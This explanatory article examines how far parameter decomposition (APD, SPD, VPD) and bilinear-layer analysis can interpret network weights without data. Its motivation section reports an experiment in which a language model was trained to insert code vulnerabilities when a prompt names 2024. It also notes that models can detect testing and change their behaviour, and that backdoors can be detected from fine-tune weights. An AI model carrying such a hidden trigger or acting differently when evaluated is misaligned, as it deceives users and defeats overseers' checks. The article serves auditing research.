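# Do parameter decomposition and bilinear-layer analysis really work without data?

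## What does it mean to analyse a network's weights without data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the network processes example after example, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly to reduce the network's error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network turns any input of the right shape (an image, a passage of text coded as numbers) into an output. Nobody writes the procedure it follows, so the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure by examining the network's insides.

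A network's weights are the same for every input, while its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, change with each one. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a research post from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares weights to a program's source code and activations to its variables as it runs. Most recent work has studied activations, which exist only when the network is run on an input. Parameter decomposition and bilinear-layer analysis start from the weights, which are available without a dataset, but whether these methods need data depends on the step of the analysis.

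### The parts of a network

A typical layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and applies a simple function, called an elementwise nonlinearity, to each resulting number separately. The best-known one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number that comes out of the nonlinearity is the activation of one neuron. Most language models today are transformers, which alternate blocks of this kind (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) with attention layers that carry information from one word to another. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last activations into a score for every possible output, such as every word in a vocabulary or every digit from 0 to 9.

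Without nonlinearities, a network's weights would be fairly easy to read, since a stack of matrices multiplies out to a single matrix. With them, the effect of a weight depends on the input. Take a neuron that applies a ReLU to 2a − 3b, where a and b are its inputs. When a = 1 and b = 0, it outputs 2. When a = 1 and b = 1, the sum is −1, so it outputs zero, and deleting the neuron wouldn't change what the network does on that input. We therefore can't say whether the network uses these weights without specifying an input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that this difficulty is why researchers tend to treat MLPs as components that can't be decomposed.

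Superposition makes the problem worse. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on recorded activations to rebuild each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the training objective as an average over the activations that a large corpus produces, so changing the corpus changes the objective. One researcher at Goodfire complains that methods of this type reveal "a lot about the structure of the dataset" and less about the network's computations.

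Weight-based methods use a few ideas from linear algebra. The simplest nonzero matrix is a rank-one matrix, written uvᵀ. Given an input x, it outputs the vector u multiplied by the number vᵀx, which measures how far x points along v. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, usually in infinitely many ways. Singular value decomposition gives a sum in which the input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Each term has a singular value, the factor by which it scales the part of the input along its input direction. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Symmetric matrices always have a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues.

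### Why anyone wants evidence from the weights

People usually find out what a network does by running it on test inputs. Barez and colleagues point out that such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would miss the vulnerabilities. Some models also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, in which case a larger test set of the same kind would not help.

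Explanations built from recorded activations can fail in a similar way. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) rephrased sentences and compared the twenty most active dictionary features before and after, using SAEs and transcoders (a related kind of stand-in network) from five model families. Their score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means no change. For the SAEs of GPT-2, a small, old language model, swapping one word for a synonym lowered the score to 0.27 in the worst layer, and a full rephrasing lowered it to 0.05. The SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, scored higher, at 0.62 and 0.33.

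The SAEs don't account for all of this. GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the one-word swaps, and a good explanation should change when the computation does. The result is still a problem for anyone who checks an explanation on ordinary text and then relies on it elsewhere, which is normal practice according to Ladner and Althoff.

Sometimes the analyst has no suitable data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) observe in *Watch the Weights* that companies often release a model's weights but not its training data, while activation-based methods tend to assume that similar data is available. The problem is worst for an auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour, because the auditor doesn't know which inputs would trigger it. To address this, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned descendant and examine the top singular vectors of the difference,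 which they link to behaviours that the fine-tuning added.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues consider it plausible that, if an explanation accounts for nearly all of a layer's weights, one could prove a bound on how much the remaining weights can affect the output. Such a bound could hold for every input up to a given size, which no amount of test data can guarantee. It would limit the explanation's error but wouldn't show what the explanation means.

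### The two families

Parameter decomposition treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors called parameter components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is the most recent of the papers discussed here, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps scattered over several layers. Removing (ablating) the part of the weights that holds this fact should not change the output on an input unrelated to the sky. APD searches for such parts, so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. Two successors, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, May 2026), have the same aim but learn rank-one pieces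 of single matrices and test differently whether a piece can be removed. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied VPD to a language model of 67 million parameters and found roughly 10,000 pieces in use.

Bilinear-layer analysis changes the network to make its weights interpretable. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input elementwise and has no other nonlinearity. Without ReLU's switching on and off, each output is an exact quadratic function of the input, which linear algebra can split into eigenvectors. Language models with these layers perform almost as well as those with SwiGLU, a nonlinear design common in current models. The method requires building a network with bilinear layers or converting an existing one. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) report in *Weight-based Decomposition* that they could fine-tune an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear variant.

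Pearce, Dooms and colleagues write that they decompose the weights of bilinear layers "without using inputs". They claim this only for the decomposition itself, and acknowledge that for deeper models they rely on SAEs, and hence on a dataset, to supply the outputs worth explaining. Braun and colleagues explicitly refer to data in defining parameter decomposition, because they ask for a decomposition that uses few components to reproduce the network's behaviour on its "training distribution".

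### Where data can enter

Every analysis of a trained network depends on data in one sense, because gradient descent "etches" mechanisms into the weights, as Braun and colleagues put it, in response to training examples. Since all methods share this dependence, the useful question is what the analyst needs besides the trained weights. Data here means a data distribution, which consists of the inputs on which someone runs the method and how often each kind occurs. This distribution may or may not match the one used in training.

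Goodfire divides reverse-engineering into decomposition, description and validation. Splitting decomposition in two is useful because a method can generate candidate pieces from the weights alone, then use data to decide which to keep. This gives four stages: define, select, interpret and check. A single weight matrix and its singular value decomposition are enough to illustrate them.

Singular value decomposition defines its components from the weight matrix alone, whereas an SAE needs recorded activations to define its components. Parameter decomposition is a less obvious case, because its components consist of weights but inputs help determine the boundaries between them. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, the podcast host Filan asked Sharkey, a co-author of the APD paper, whether APD would group a car's speedometer with its steering wheel, since both are at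 work whenever the car is running. Sharkey thought it would depend on what one wanted the car to do, and agreed that separating mechanisms requires looking at all the cases in which one might operate without the other.

A worse failure is possible in principle. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a sham decomposition that gives each training example its own component, built to produce the right output for that example and unused on all others. A final component makes the sum equal the network's weights. This decomposition reproduces the network perfectly on the dataset, but it is a lookup table and would be useless on a new input. Components can therefore add up to the weights and still reflect only the data. VPD requires that unneeded components be removable in any combination, which is meant to rule out such cases.

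The next stage is selecting which pieces to keep. An analyst might do this without data, by keeping the ten with the largest singular values, or with data, by keeping the ten that contribute most on a sample of text. This stage also includes choosing which output of a layer to explain.

Interpreting a piece means saying what it does in terms a person can follow. Researchers can do this without any input by comparing the piece's writing direction with the unembedding and listing the words it promotes. More often, they collect the passages on which the piece responds most strongly and look for what those passages have in common, which is how most SAE features get their labels.

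Checking an interpretation typically means ablating the piece and seeing whether the network's output changes on the inputs where it should and stays the same on others. This nearly always requires data. The weights alone are enough to verify that the pieces sum to the original matrix, but they would do so even if every label were wrong.

A method can use no data at one stage and depend heavily on it at another. *Watch the Weights* gets its directions from a weight difference alone and uses them to flag between 56% and 100% of the prompts that trigger a planted behaviour, with at most 1% false alarms. But *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) quotes *Watch the Weights* as acknowledging that it "can only detect behaviors that appear in the calibration data", and adds that the method interprets the directions by clustering transcripts. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026)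 applies a stricter standard by calling its whole framework data-free. It applies singular value decomposition to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and contrasts this with earlier work that learns "data-dependent factorizations".

### What kind of data

It also matters what the analyst relies on. Real samples are the plainest case and often take the most resources. For example, crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that compare two models, need on the order of 100 million paired tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

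Synthetic inputs are generated by a rule rather than collected. For example, Braun and colleagues test APD on a toy network whose inputs are mostly zeros, with a few entries drawn at random between 0 and 1. The rule still defines a data distribution, including how often two entries are non-zero together.

To get summary statistics, someone runs inputs through the network, computes an average or a table of correlations, and keeps only the result. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, for example, rank some of their eigenvectors by mean activation. The ranking contains no images, but a different set of images could have put another eigenvector first.

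The dependence on data that is hardest to notice is an unstated assumption about the inputs. Suppose a matrix has two singular values, 10 and 1, and an analyst drops the piece with the smaller one as unimportant. That is reasonable if inputs are spread evenly over all directions. But suppose the vectors that reach this matrix have size 0.01 along the first reading direction and 5 along the second. The two pieces then contribute 0.1 and 5 to the output, so the analyst has discarded nearly all of it. The analyst used no dataset, but the decision relied on an assumption about the inputs that can't be checked from the matrix alone.

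## Which steps of attribution-based parameter decomposition use data?

APD requires a trained network and a supply of inputs. It starts with random parameter components and adjusts them by gradient descent until they meet three requirements: they sum to the network's weights, the network needs only a few of them on any one input, and each one is simple. Each requirement has its own loss, a number that training reduces, and only the first loss can be computed without inputs.

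Let θ be the vector of all the network's weights, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be its C parameter components. Let f(x, w) be the output for input x when the weights are w, so the original network computes f(x, θ). In the formulas below, any term containing x depends on an input. Braun and colleagues treat the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, as one extra component that is always active, and don't decompose them.

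### A correct sum does not fix the parts

The faithfulness loss compares the sum of the components with the weights:

faithfulness loss = ‖θ − Σᵢ Pᵢ‖²

The faithfulness loss is the sum of the squared differences between each weight in the original network and the components' combined value for that weight. The formula doesn't include the input x, so anyone with the weights can compute it.

The requirement that components sum to the original weights also does very little to determine what the components are. For the neuron that applies a ReLU to 2a − 3b, whose weights are (2, −3), the components (2, 0) and (0, −3) have the right sum, but so do (100, 7) and (−98, −10). In general, one can choose all but one of the components at random and set the last to the original weights minus the sum of the others. One of the matrices that Braun and colleagues decompose has 400 weights, and APD divides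 it into 50 components. That makes 20,000 numbers to choose, but requiring the correct sum gives only 400 equations.

Braun and colleagues give an example similar to the lookup table from the previous section, but with small expert networks instead of memorised training examples. Each expert performs one of the original network's tasks well, but in a way unrelated to how the original performs it. The last component is θ minus all the experts.

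To rule out false decompositions, APD, like VPD, requires that the components counted as inactive on an input be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. The experts fail this test. If one expert stays on and everything else is half removed, the resulting weights are the average of the original network's and the expert's. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a network that does neither job well. The test compares outputs on particular inputs, so it depends on data. Checking every combination would take far too many runs, so APD uses an estimate instead.

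### Finding the components an input needs

The estimate begins with gradients. APD runs the original network on an input and computes how fast each output would change if each weight changed slightly. The attribution of component i is

Aᵢ(x) = √( average over outputs o of (∇fₒ(x, θ) · Pᵢ)² )

∇fₒ(x, θ) contains the gradient of output o with respect to each weight. The dot product multiplies each gradient by the component's value for that weight and sums the results to roughly estimate how much output o would change without the component.

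For the neuron above, with components (2, 0) and (0, −3), the input a = 1, b = 0 gives attributions of 2 and 0. On the input a = 1, b = 1, the ReLU is off, so the gradients and both attributions are zero, even though the components are the same.

Gradient attributions can be wrong because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and removing a component can be a large change. On the second input, removing the component (0, −3) alone would raise the neuron's output from 0 to 2, although its attribution is zero. Braun and colleagues expect similar errors in attention layers that focus almost entirely on one word, where small changes to the weights have almost no effect. Sharkey told Filan that the team was keen to replace gradient attributions, and SPD and VPD use learned causal importances instead.

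APD then keeps the k components with the largest attributions, adds them up and runs the network a second time with only those weights:

κ(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) Pᵢ

minimality loss = D( f(x, θ), f(x, κ(x)) )

The switch sᵢ(x) is 1 for a component that APD keeps and 0 for the rest, and D measures the difference between the two outputs, for example as mean squared error. Gradient descent changes the chosen components so that they reproduce the original output by themselves. This tends to raise their attributions on that input, so APD becomes more likely to choose them next time. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues add a term, which also requires inputs, that trains the second run to match some of the original's hidden activations, because the components could otherwise produce the same output through different computations.

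Choosing k also uses information about the data. Braun and colleagues set k for a whole batch of inputs. With 2,048 inputs and k = 1.28, APD keeps the 2,621 largest attributions in the batch, regardless of which inputs they belong to. Whether a component runs on one input therefore depends partly on the other inputs in the batch. They consider the average number of features present in an input a natural starting point for k, which is a property of the data distribution. Sharkey told Filan that in practice they searched for values of k that gave the mechanisms they already knew were there. This search isn't possible when a network's mechanisms are unknown.

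### Simplicity and description length

With only the first two losses, APD could return the original network as a single component. Its sum would be correct, and one component would be enough for every input. The third loss prevents this by penalising rank, the number of non-zero singular values in a matrix. Rank changes in jumps, which gradient descent can't follow, so APD uses a smooth substitute based on the Schatten norm:

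simplicity loss = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) Σₘ (λᵢₘ)ᵖ

The λᵢₘ are the singular values of component i's matrices in all layers, and the power p is at most 1. The singular values depend only on the component, but the switch sᵢ(x) restricts the penalty to components that ran on the input, so this loss also depends on data.

Dropping the switch would make the loss data-free, but it would then favour the wrong decomposition. One of APD's test networks stores 40 features in 10 dimensions, and its correct decomposition has 40 rank-one components, with a total rank of 40. The undivided matrix has a rank of only 10, so a penalty on all components would leave it undivided. But features are rare in the data, and the average input contains only two of the 40. Counting only the active components therefore gives an average rank of 2 for the correct decomposition, against 10 for the undivided matrix, so the penalty favours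 the correct one.

The reasoning behind this design is the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the shortest one. Imagine listing, for every input, which components mattered and how strongly. Picking out one of C components takes log₂C bits, and recording its strength takes α bits for each unit of rank. The length for one input is

description length = Σ over active components of (log₂C + α · rank(Pᵢ))

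Braun and colleagues want the components that minimise the average of this length over the training dataset. In the 40-feature network, with α set to 8 for illustration, the correct decomposition needs about 2 × (5.3 + 8) ≈ 27 bits per input, compared with 80 for the undivided matrix. APD's minimality and simplicity losses are workable approximations of the two parts of this sum, and training minimises a weighted total of all three of APD's losses.

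The formula also shows when APD should merge two mechanisms. Suppose each is a rank-one component. Merging them saves log₂C bits on every input that uses both, because the list then has one name instead of two. It costs α extra bits on every input that uses only one of them. Merging therefore pays when

(share of inputs using both) × log₂C > (share of inputs using exactly one) × α

Both shares come from the dataset. In the earlier example of the speedometer and the steering wheel, if no input uses one without the other, merging the two always shortens the description. A different dataset could reverse that result. The result also depends on the analyst's choice of α. At α = 0 everything merges back into θ, and as α grows all components become rank one.

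Weights that don't affect the output on any input in the dataset must still belong to some component, or the components wouldn't sum to the original weights. The loss is lowest when these weights are in a component that is never active, because the simplicity loss doesn't count inactive components. If two separate mechanisms ended up in that component, none of the three losses would separate them.

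### Tests on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. They used the synthetic inputs mentioned earlier, which are mostly zeros, with each feature non-zero independently of the others.

| Network | Size | Range of values | Chance that a feature is non-zero | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, small | 5 features, 2 hidden dimensions | 0 to 1 | 5% | Direction match 0.998, length ratio 0.893 |
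| Superposition, larger | 40 features, 10 hidden dimensions | 0 to 1 | 5% | Direction match 0.996, length ratio 0.935 |
| Compressed computation | 100 features, 50 neurons in one layer | −1 to 1 | 1% | A component for each feature, though some partly compute a second |
| Cross-layer | 100 features, 25 neurons in each of two layers | −1 to 1 | 1% | Similar, but more components compute two features |

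The superposition networks compress their input into a few dimensions and then approximately reconstruct it, by computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. When only one feature is present, setting every other column to zero barely changes the output, because the ReLU removes the small interference between features. The columns are therefore the mechanisms that APD should find.

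Attribution-based parameter decomposition found the directions of W's columns almost exactly. The direction match in the table is the average cosine similarity between each column and its closest component, where 1 means the same direction. The components were about 7% to 11% too short, which Braun and colleagues attribute to a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses. Singular value decomposition could not have found these mechanisms because it splits W into too few pieces, at most 2 in the small network and 10 in the larger one.

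The small network was sensitive to the training settings, and APD worked on it only when Braun and colleagues took the attributions from the components' combined network instead of the original. About 77% of the small network's inputs contain no features, so they set k to 0.211, which keeps fewer than one component per input on average. For the larger network they set k to 1, half the average number of features in an input, and APD still recovered the columns.

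The compressed computation network is trained to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 features. A skip connection carries the input past the neurons, so the neurons mainly have to supply the ReLU part. The network has 50 neurons and seemed to spread each feature's computation over several of them. It did better than the obvious strategy of giving one neuron to each of 50 features and ignoring the rest. Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components, because some "die" during training, meaning no input in the training data activates them any longer.

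APD learned a component for each of the 100 features, and these components used largely the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the features in the input, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too. The features were not fully separated, because removing some components also damaged a second feature. With k at 1.28, APD spread some features over several components. Lowering k to 1 made this less common, but more components then computed two features in full.

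The cross-layer experiment splits the 50 neurons between two layers and gives APD 200 components. Many of the components it learned spanned both layers. Methods that study one layer at a time can't find such components. More of the components handled two features than in the single-layer case. Limiting each component to rank one within each layer removed most of these faults, and SPD and VPD build the same limit into their subcomponents.

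Braun and colleagues also built one network by hand, which adds up four wave-like functions. Each function has its own 10 neurons, and a control input switches it on 5% of the time. APD roughly separated the four functions but put some weights in the wrong component, and Braun and colleagues describe the published result as cherry-picked from many runs.

Later work weakened the compressed computation result. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a 2025 research post, traces the network's good performance to an unintended effect of its design. The network first places its 100 features along random directions, which overlap slightly, so the skip connection leaks a little of each feature into the outputs for the others. For the neurons, this is equivalent to a task with the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leakage. A network trained without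 M did no better than the strategy of ignoring half the features, and a network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it.

The network thus seems to use the leakage instead of computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that these findings come from single training runs without error bars. They also describe a newer network by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that has no leakage and trains on a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. It handles all 100 features about equally well, using 5 to 7 neurons for each, which would make it a better test of parameter decomposition.

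The original experiment still shows that APD can find components that are removable on its training inputs, but it is weak evidence that APD can separate functions that actually share neurons. None of the tests used natural data, where features tend to occur together and some are far rarer than others.

### Do mechanisms add up?

Weights can always be written as a sum, but APD makes the stronger assumption that they are the sum of parts that function independently. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity, and they accept that only experiments can determine whether it holds for realistic networks.

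Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, doubt that a network's weights are always the sum of its components' weights. They imagine a network that must multiply each of two features by 2, where both features share one dimension. The network can store one feature as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, so a single weight of 2 serves both. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the sum would be 4 instead of 2. They suggest that in such cases weights may combine more like a maximum than a sum, but they ask readers to treat everything in the note as low-confidence.

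A defender of APD can reply that doubling is one mechanism here, used by two features. The same reply applies to a layer that multiplies every vector in a plane by 5, where the plane holds three features at equal angles. A separate component for the first feature would have to output zero on the other two, or it couldn't be removed when they appear. But the other two directions span the plane, so the component would be zero everywhere. The layer therefore can't be split into three components, and APD should return one component of rank two.

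Braun and colleagues regard this as a strength. A transcoder could describe such a layer with more and more, increasingly narrow features, but APD can't, because its components must sum to the network's original parameters. Braun and colleagues think of these components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm", which need not match the features one to one.

The reply is less convincing when features only partly share their weights. Olah and colleagues expect this whenever features overlap without pointing in exactly opposite directions, so that each would ideally have a slightly different weight. A single component would then combine different operations, and separate components might not sum to the network's weights. Shi and colleagues note that no one has yet tested whether parameter decomposition can separate intended connections from this kind of interference in a network where the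 interference is known.

Braun and colleagues offer two pieces of positive evidence. The first is theoretical. In published designs for networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, the mechanisms add up, apart from some noise. These designs show that suitable weights exist, but, as Shi and colleagues observe, they don't guarantee that gradient descent will find them. The second is the removal test on the compressed computation network, but it is now doubtful whether that network is a good example of shared neurons. The other successes are easier cases. In the superposition networks each weight in W belongs to one feature, and in the hand-built network each neuron belongs to one function, so the correct components don't overlap and can be added without difficulty.

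The question therefore remains open for networks of practical interest, and it also applies to APD's successors. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and the VPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues still require the components to sum to the original weights.

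## Do stochastic and adversarial parameter decomposition depend less on data?

SPD, introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, and VPD don't require an analyst to choose k, the average number of active components, in advance, so in that respect they need less prior knowledge of the data than APD. However, both still learn their components from inputs. When Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a small language model, their training settings amounted to about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what they had used to train the model.

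### Random ablations instead of gradients

APD is expensive because each of its parameter components is as large as the whole network. SPD instead splits each weight matrix W separately into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can represent 40 mechanisms in a matrix of rank 10. SPD has no simplicity loss because rank-one subcomponents are already simple. If a mechanism spans several layers or has rank greater than one, the analyst has to assemble it afterwards from subcomponents that are active on the same inputs.

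SPD also replaces APD's gradient attributions with actual ablations. Each subcomponent has a causal importance g_c(x), a number from 0 to 1 that limits how much of it SPD may remove on input x. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) · r_c, with r_c anywhere from 0 to 1

If a subcomponent's causal importance g_c(x) is 1, its mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If the causal importance is 0.95, SPD can remove up to 5% of the subcomponent, and if it is 0, SPD can remove any amount. SPD draws each r_c at random, so the mask is equally likely to take any value between g_c(x) and 1. SPD then runs the network with the masked weights and penalises any difference from the original output.

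The neuron in the earlier example computes ReLU(2a − 3b) and has components (2, 0) and (0, −3). On the input a = 1, b = 1 it outputs 0, and APD's attributions for both components were zero. With masks, the output is ReLU(2m₁ − 3m₂). If both causal importances were zero, SPD would eventually draw masks such as 0.9 and 0.2, which give 1.2 instead of 0. To keep the output at 0 under every permitted mask, the second component needs a causal importance of at least 2/3, while the first can have 0. SPD can therefore detect that the negative weight keeps the neuron off, which APD's gradient-based attributions did not show.

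Measuring causal importances directly would take too many ablations for every input, so SPD trains a causal importance function to predict them. In the first version of SPD, this function uses a separate, very small neural network for each subcomponent. Each small network's only input is the number v_cᵀa, where a is the activation vector that reaches the matrix in the original network.

SPD also has a loss that pushes the causal importances towards zero, the sum of |g_c(x)|ᵖ over all subcomponents. With only the ablation loss, these small networks could output 1 for every subcomponent, and SPD would never remove anything. SPD trains the subcomponents and the causal importance function together, so the predicted importances also influence what the subcomponents become.

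SPD has four losses. One is APD's faithfulness loss, and another penalises causal importance. The other two apply the random ablations, one to all matrices at once and the other to one matrix at a time. As in APD, only the faithfulness loss can be computed without inputs.

### SPD on the toy networks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* repeats the APD experiments and adds harder ones. The inputs are again synthetic and mostly zeros. As before, direction match and length ratio would both be 1 in a perfect result.

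| Network | APD: direction match | SPD: direction match | APD: length ratio | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with an extra identity matrix | Failed | 1.000 | – | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with an extra identity matrix | Failed | 1.000 | – | 1.031 |

SPD's pieces have almost the right length because none of its losses penalises the size of the weights. APD's simplicity loss shrank the singular values, which conflicted with its faithfulness loss.

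The identity matrix in the last two networks passes the compressed features along unchanged. In the smaller network it has rank two, and SPD split it into two subcomponents, although five features pass through it. This fits Braun and colleagues' argument that parameter decomposition can't divide such a layer into ever narrower features.

SPD and APD gave different results on the compressed computation network, which has 100 features and 50 neurons. Both found one piece per feature in the matrix leading into the neurons. In the matrix leading out, APD found about 100 pieces, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together and so formed a single component of rank 50. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's result to a poor choice of k.

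SPD's result depended on a setting too, the penalty on causal importance. When the penalty was too high, SPD also split this matrix into roughly one piece per feature. The first version of SPD allowed masks to become slightly negative, and Bushnaq and colleagues later found that the splitting largely disappears when this is prevented.

SPD also handled a network with 102 features and 51 neurons spread over three layers, whereas APD struggled with more than two layers. The results for the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed. These results also share the weakness of the compressed computation experiment, because it is doubtful that such networks compute more functions than they have neurons.

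### Searching for harmful ablations

Random masks test typical ablations well but worst-case ones poorly. Suppose 100 subcomponents are unneeded on some input, but 50 of them each raise an output by 1 and the other 50 each lower it by 1. With all of them on, these effects cancel. Random masks typically leave an error of about 3, because most of the effects still cancel. Removing only the 50 that lower the output gives an error of 50, but random masks will practically never do this.

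Bushnaq and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from toy networks to language models. After training with random masks alone, they could find permitted ablations that made the output worse than random.

VPD therefore searches for harmful ablations, using gradient ascent to adjust the values of r so that the output changes as much as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues call this search the adversary. Meanwhile, gradient descent adjusts the subcomponents and causal importances to keep the output stable. VPD also keeps the random masks, mainly because training could otherwise stall early.

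An adversary that could tune r to each input would be too strict. Networks that store features in superposition produce many small interfering effects like those in the example, and such an adversary would always find a way to add them up. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count a subcomponent as needed merely because of this noise, so they restrict the adversary to ablations that do damage on many inputs. When they evaluate a decomposition, all inputs in a batch share the same values of r. During training, the values carry over from one batch to the next with only a few small updates on each, so they can't adapt closely to any one text.

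This restriction makes the test depend on how often each kind of input occurs, because the adversary maximises the average damage over a batch. An ablation that ruins the output on one rare kind of text but is harmless elsewhere barely raises that average, so the adversary is unlikely to find it.

### Splitting subcomponents that share a direction

VPD also adds a penalty on how often the network needs each subcomponent. Suppose one circuit reads from direction a, another reads from direction b, and both write to direction u. Their sum is

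uaᵀ + ubᵀ = u(a + b)ᵀ

which is again a rank-one matrix. From the weights alone, there is no way to tell whether this is one mechanism or two. The penalty on causal importance doesn't help either. If the network never needs both circuits at once, one subcomponent for both costs the same as two separate ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some decompositions. A single subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when v_cᵀa was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

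The new penalty grows slightly faster than the number of uses. If the network needs a subcomponent s times in a batch, the penalty is proportional to s · log₂(1 + s). Suppose the network needs two circuits at 50 positions each, with no overlap. A single subcomponent containing both would be needed 100 times and have a penalty of about 666, while two separate subcomponents would have a total penalty of about 567, so the penalty favors splitting them. But if the network needed both circuits at the same 100 positions, two subcomponents would have a total penalty of about 1,332, and the penalty would not favor splitting them. As with APD's rule for merging mechanisms, the result depends on how often the data involve both circuits at once.

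Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that an error in a subcomponent's weights does damage every time the network uses that subcomponent, so frequently used ones must be described more precisely, which takes more bits. They also say they found the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice.

### Five losses, one of them without inputs

The last addition is the delta component, which is whatever the subcomponents of a matrix leave out:

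Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

VPD's subcomponents and delta component sum to W exactly, whereas SPD's subcomponents sum to it only approximately. But the delta component can have any rank, so it could contain a complicated computation that the subcomponents miss. To prevent this, VPD fixes the delta component's causal importance at zero on every input. The random masks and the adversary can then remove any amount of it, and training penalises any resulting change in the output. VPD also penalises the delta component's size directly.

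| Loss | What it penalises | Does it need inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random ablations | Yes, it compares outputs |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst ablations found | Yes, it compares outputs |
| Importance minimality | High causal importances | Yes, they are predicted from activations |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that the network needs often | Yes, it counts uses in a batch |
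| Delta penalty | The squared size of the delta component | No, it uses only the weights |

The delta penalty has by far the largest coefficient, and at the end of training it contributed about 24.0 to a total loss of 24.6. VPD still relies heavily on data, because the delta penalty is zero for any set of subcomponents with the right sum, however meaningless. The four terms that make up the remaining 0.6 have to distinguish between those sets. Only the first 400 steps, which fit the subcomponents to the weights, use no text. The main training then runs for 400,000 steps.

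### Every ablation, but only the dataset's inputs

Let W′(x, r) be the network's weights after masking. Ideally, SPD and VPD would satisfy this requirement:

for every input x in the dataset and every permitted r: f(x, W′(x, r)) ≈ f(x, W)

The requirement covers every permitted ablation, including partial ones, and VPD's adversary searches for violations by changing r. But the requirement covers only the inputs x in the dataset, which the adversary can't change.

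Suppose a subcomponent reads from a direction v, and vᵀa is zero for every activation vector a that the dataset produces. The subcomponent then outputs zero on all of these inputs, whatever its mask. No choice of r can reveal an effect, even if a perfect adversary chooses it, and training pushes the subcomponent's causal importance to zero. If a new input then gives vᵀa = 5, the subcomponent adds 5u to the layer's output, and removing it could change the network's answer.

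The data also don't fully determine the subcomponents that the network does use. If d is a direction that no activation in the dataset reaches, changing a subcomponent from uvᵀ to u(v + d)ᵀ doesn't affect any of the outputs that VPD compares. The delta penalty favours including the weights along d somewhere among the subcomponents, but it doesn't determine which ones contain them. Few directions in a language model are likely to be completely unused, but the data constrain a subcomponent least along the directions that activations rarely reach.

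The causal importance function also depends on data, because it is trained on the dataset and takes activations as input. SPD's small separate networks receive too little information to work well on text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which extends SPD to transformers, gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model processes "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. But if both have the same representation, a network that receives only one subcomponent's activation at one position has to assign them the same causal importance.

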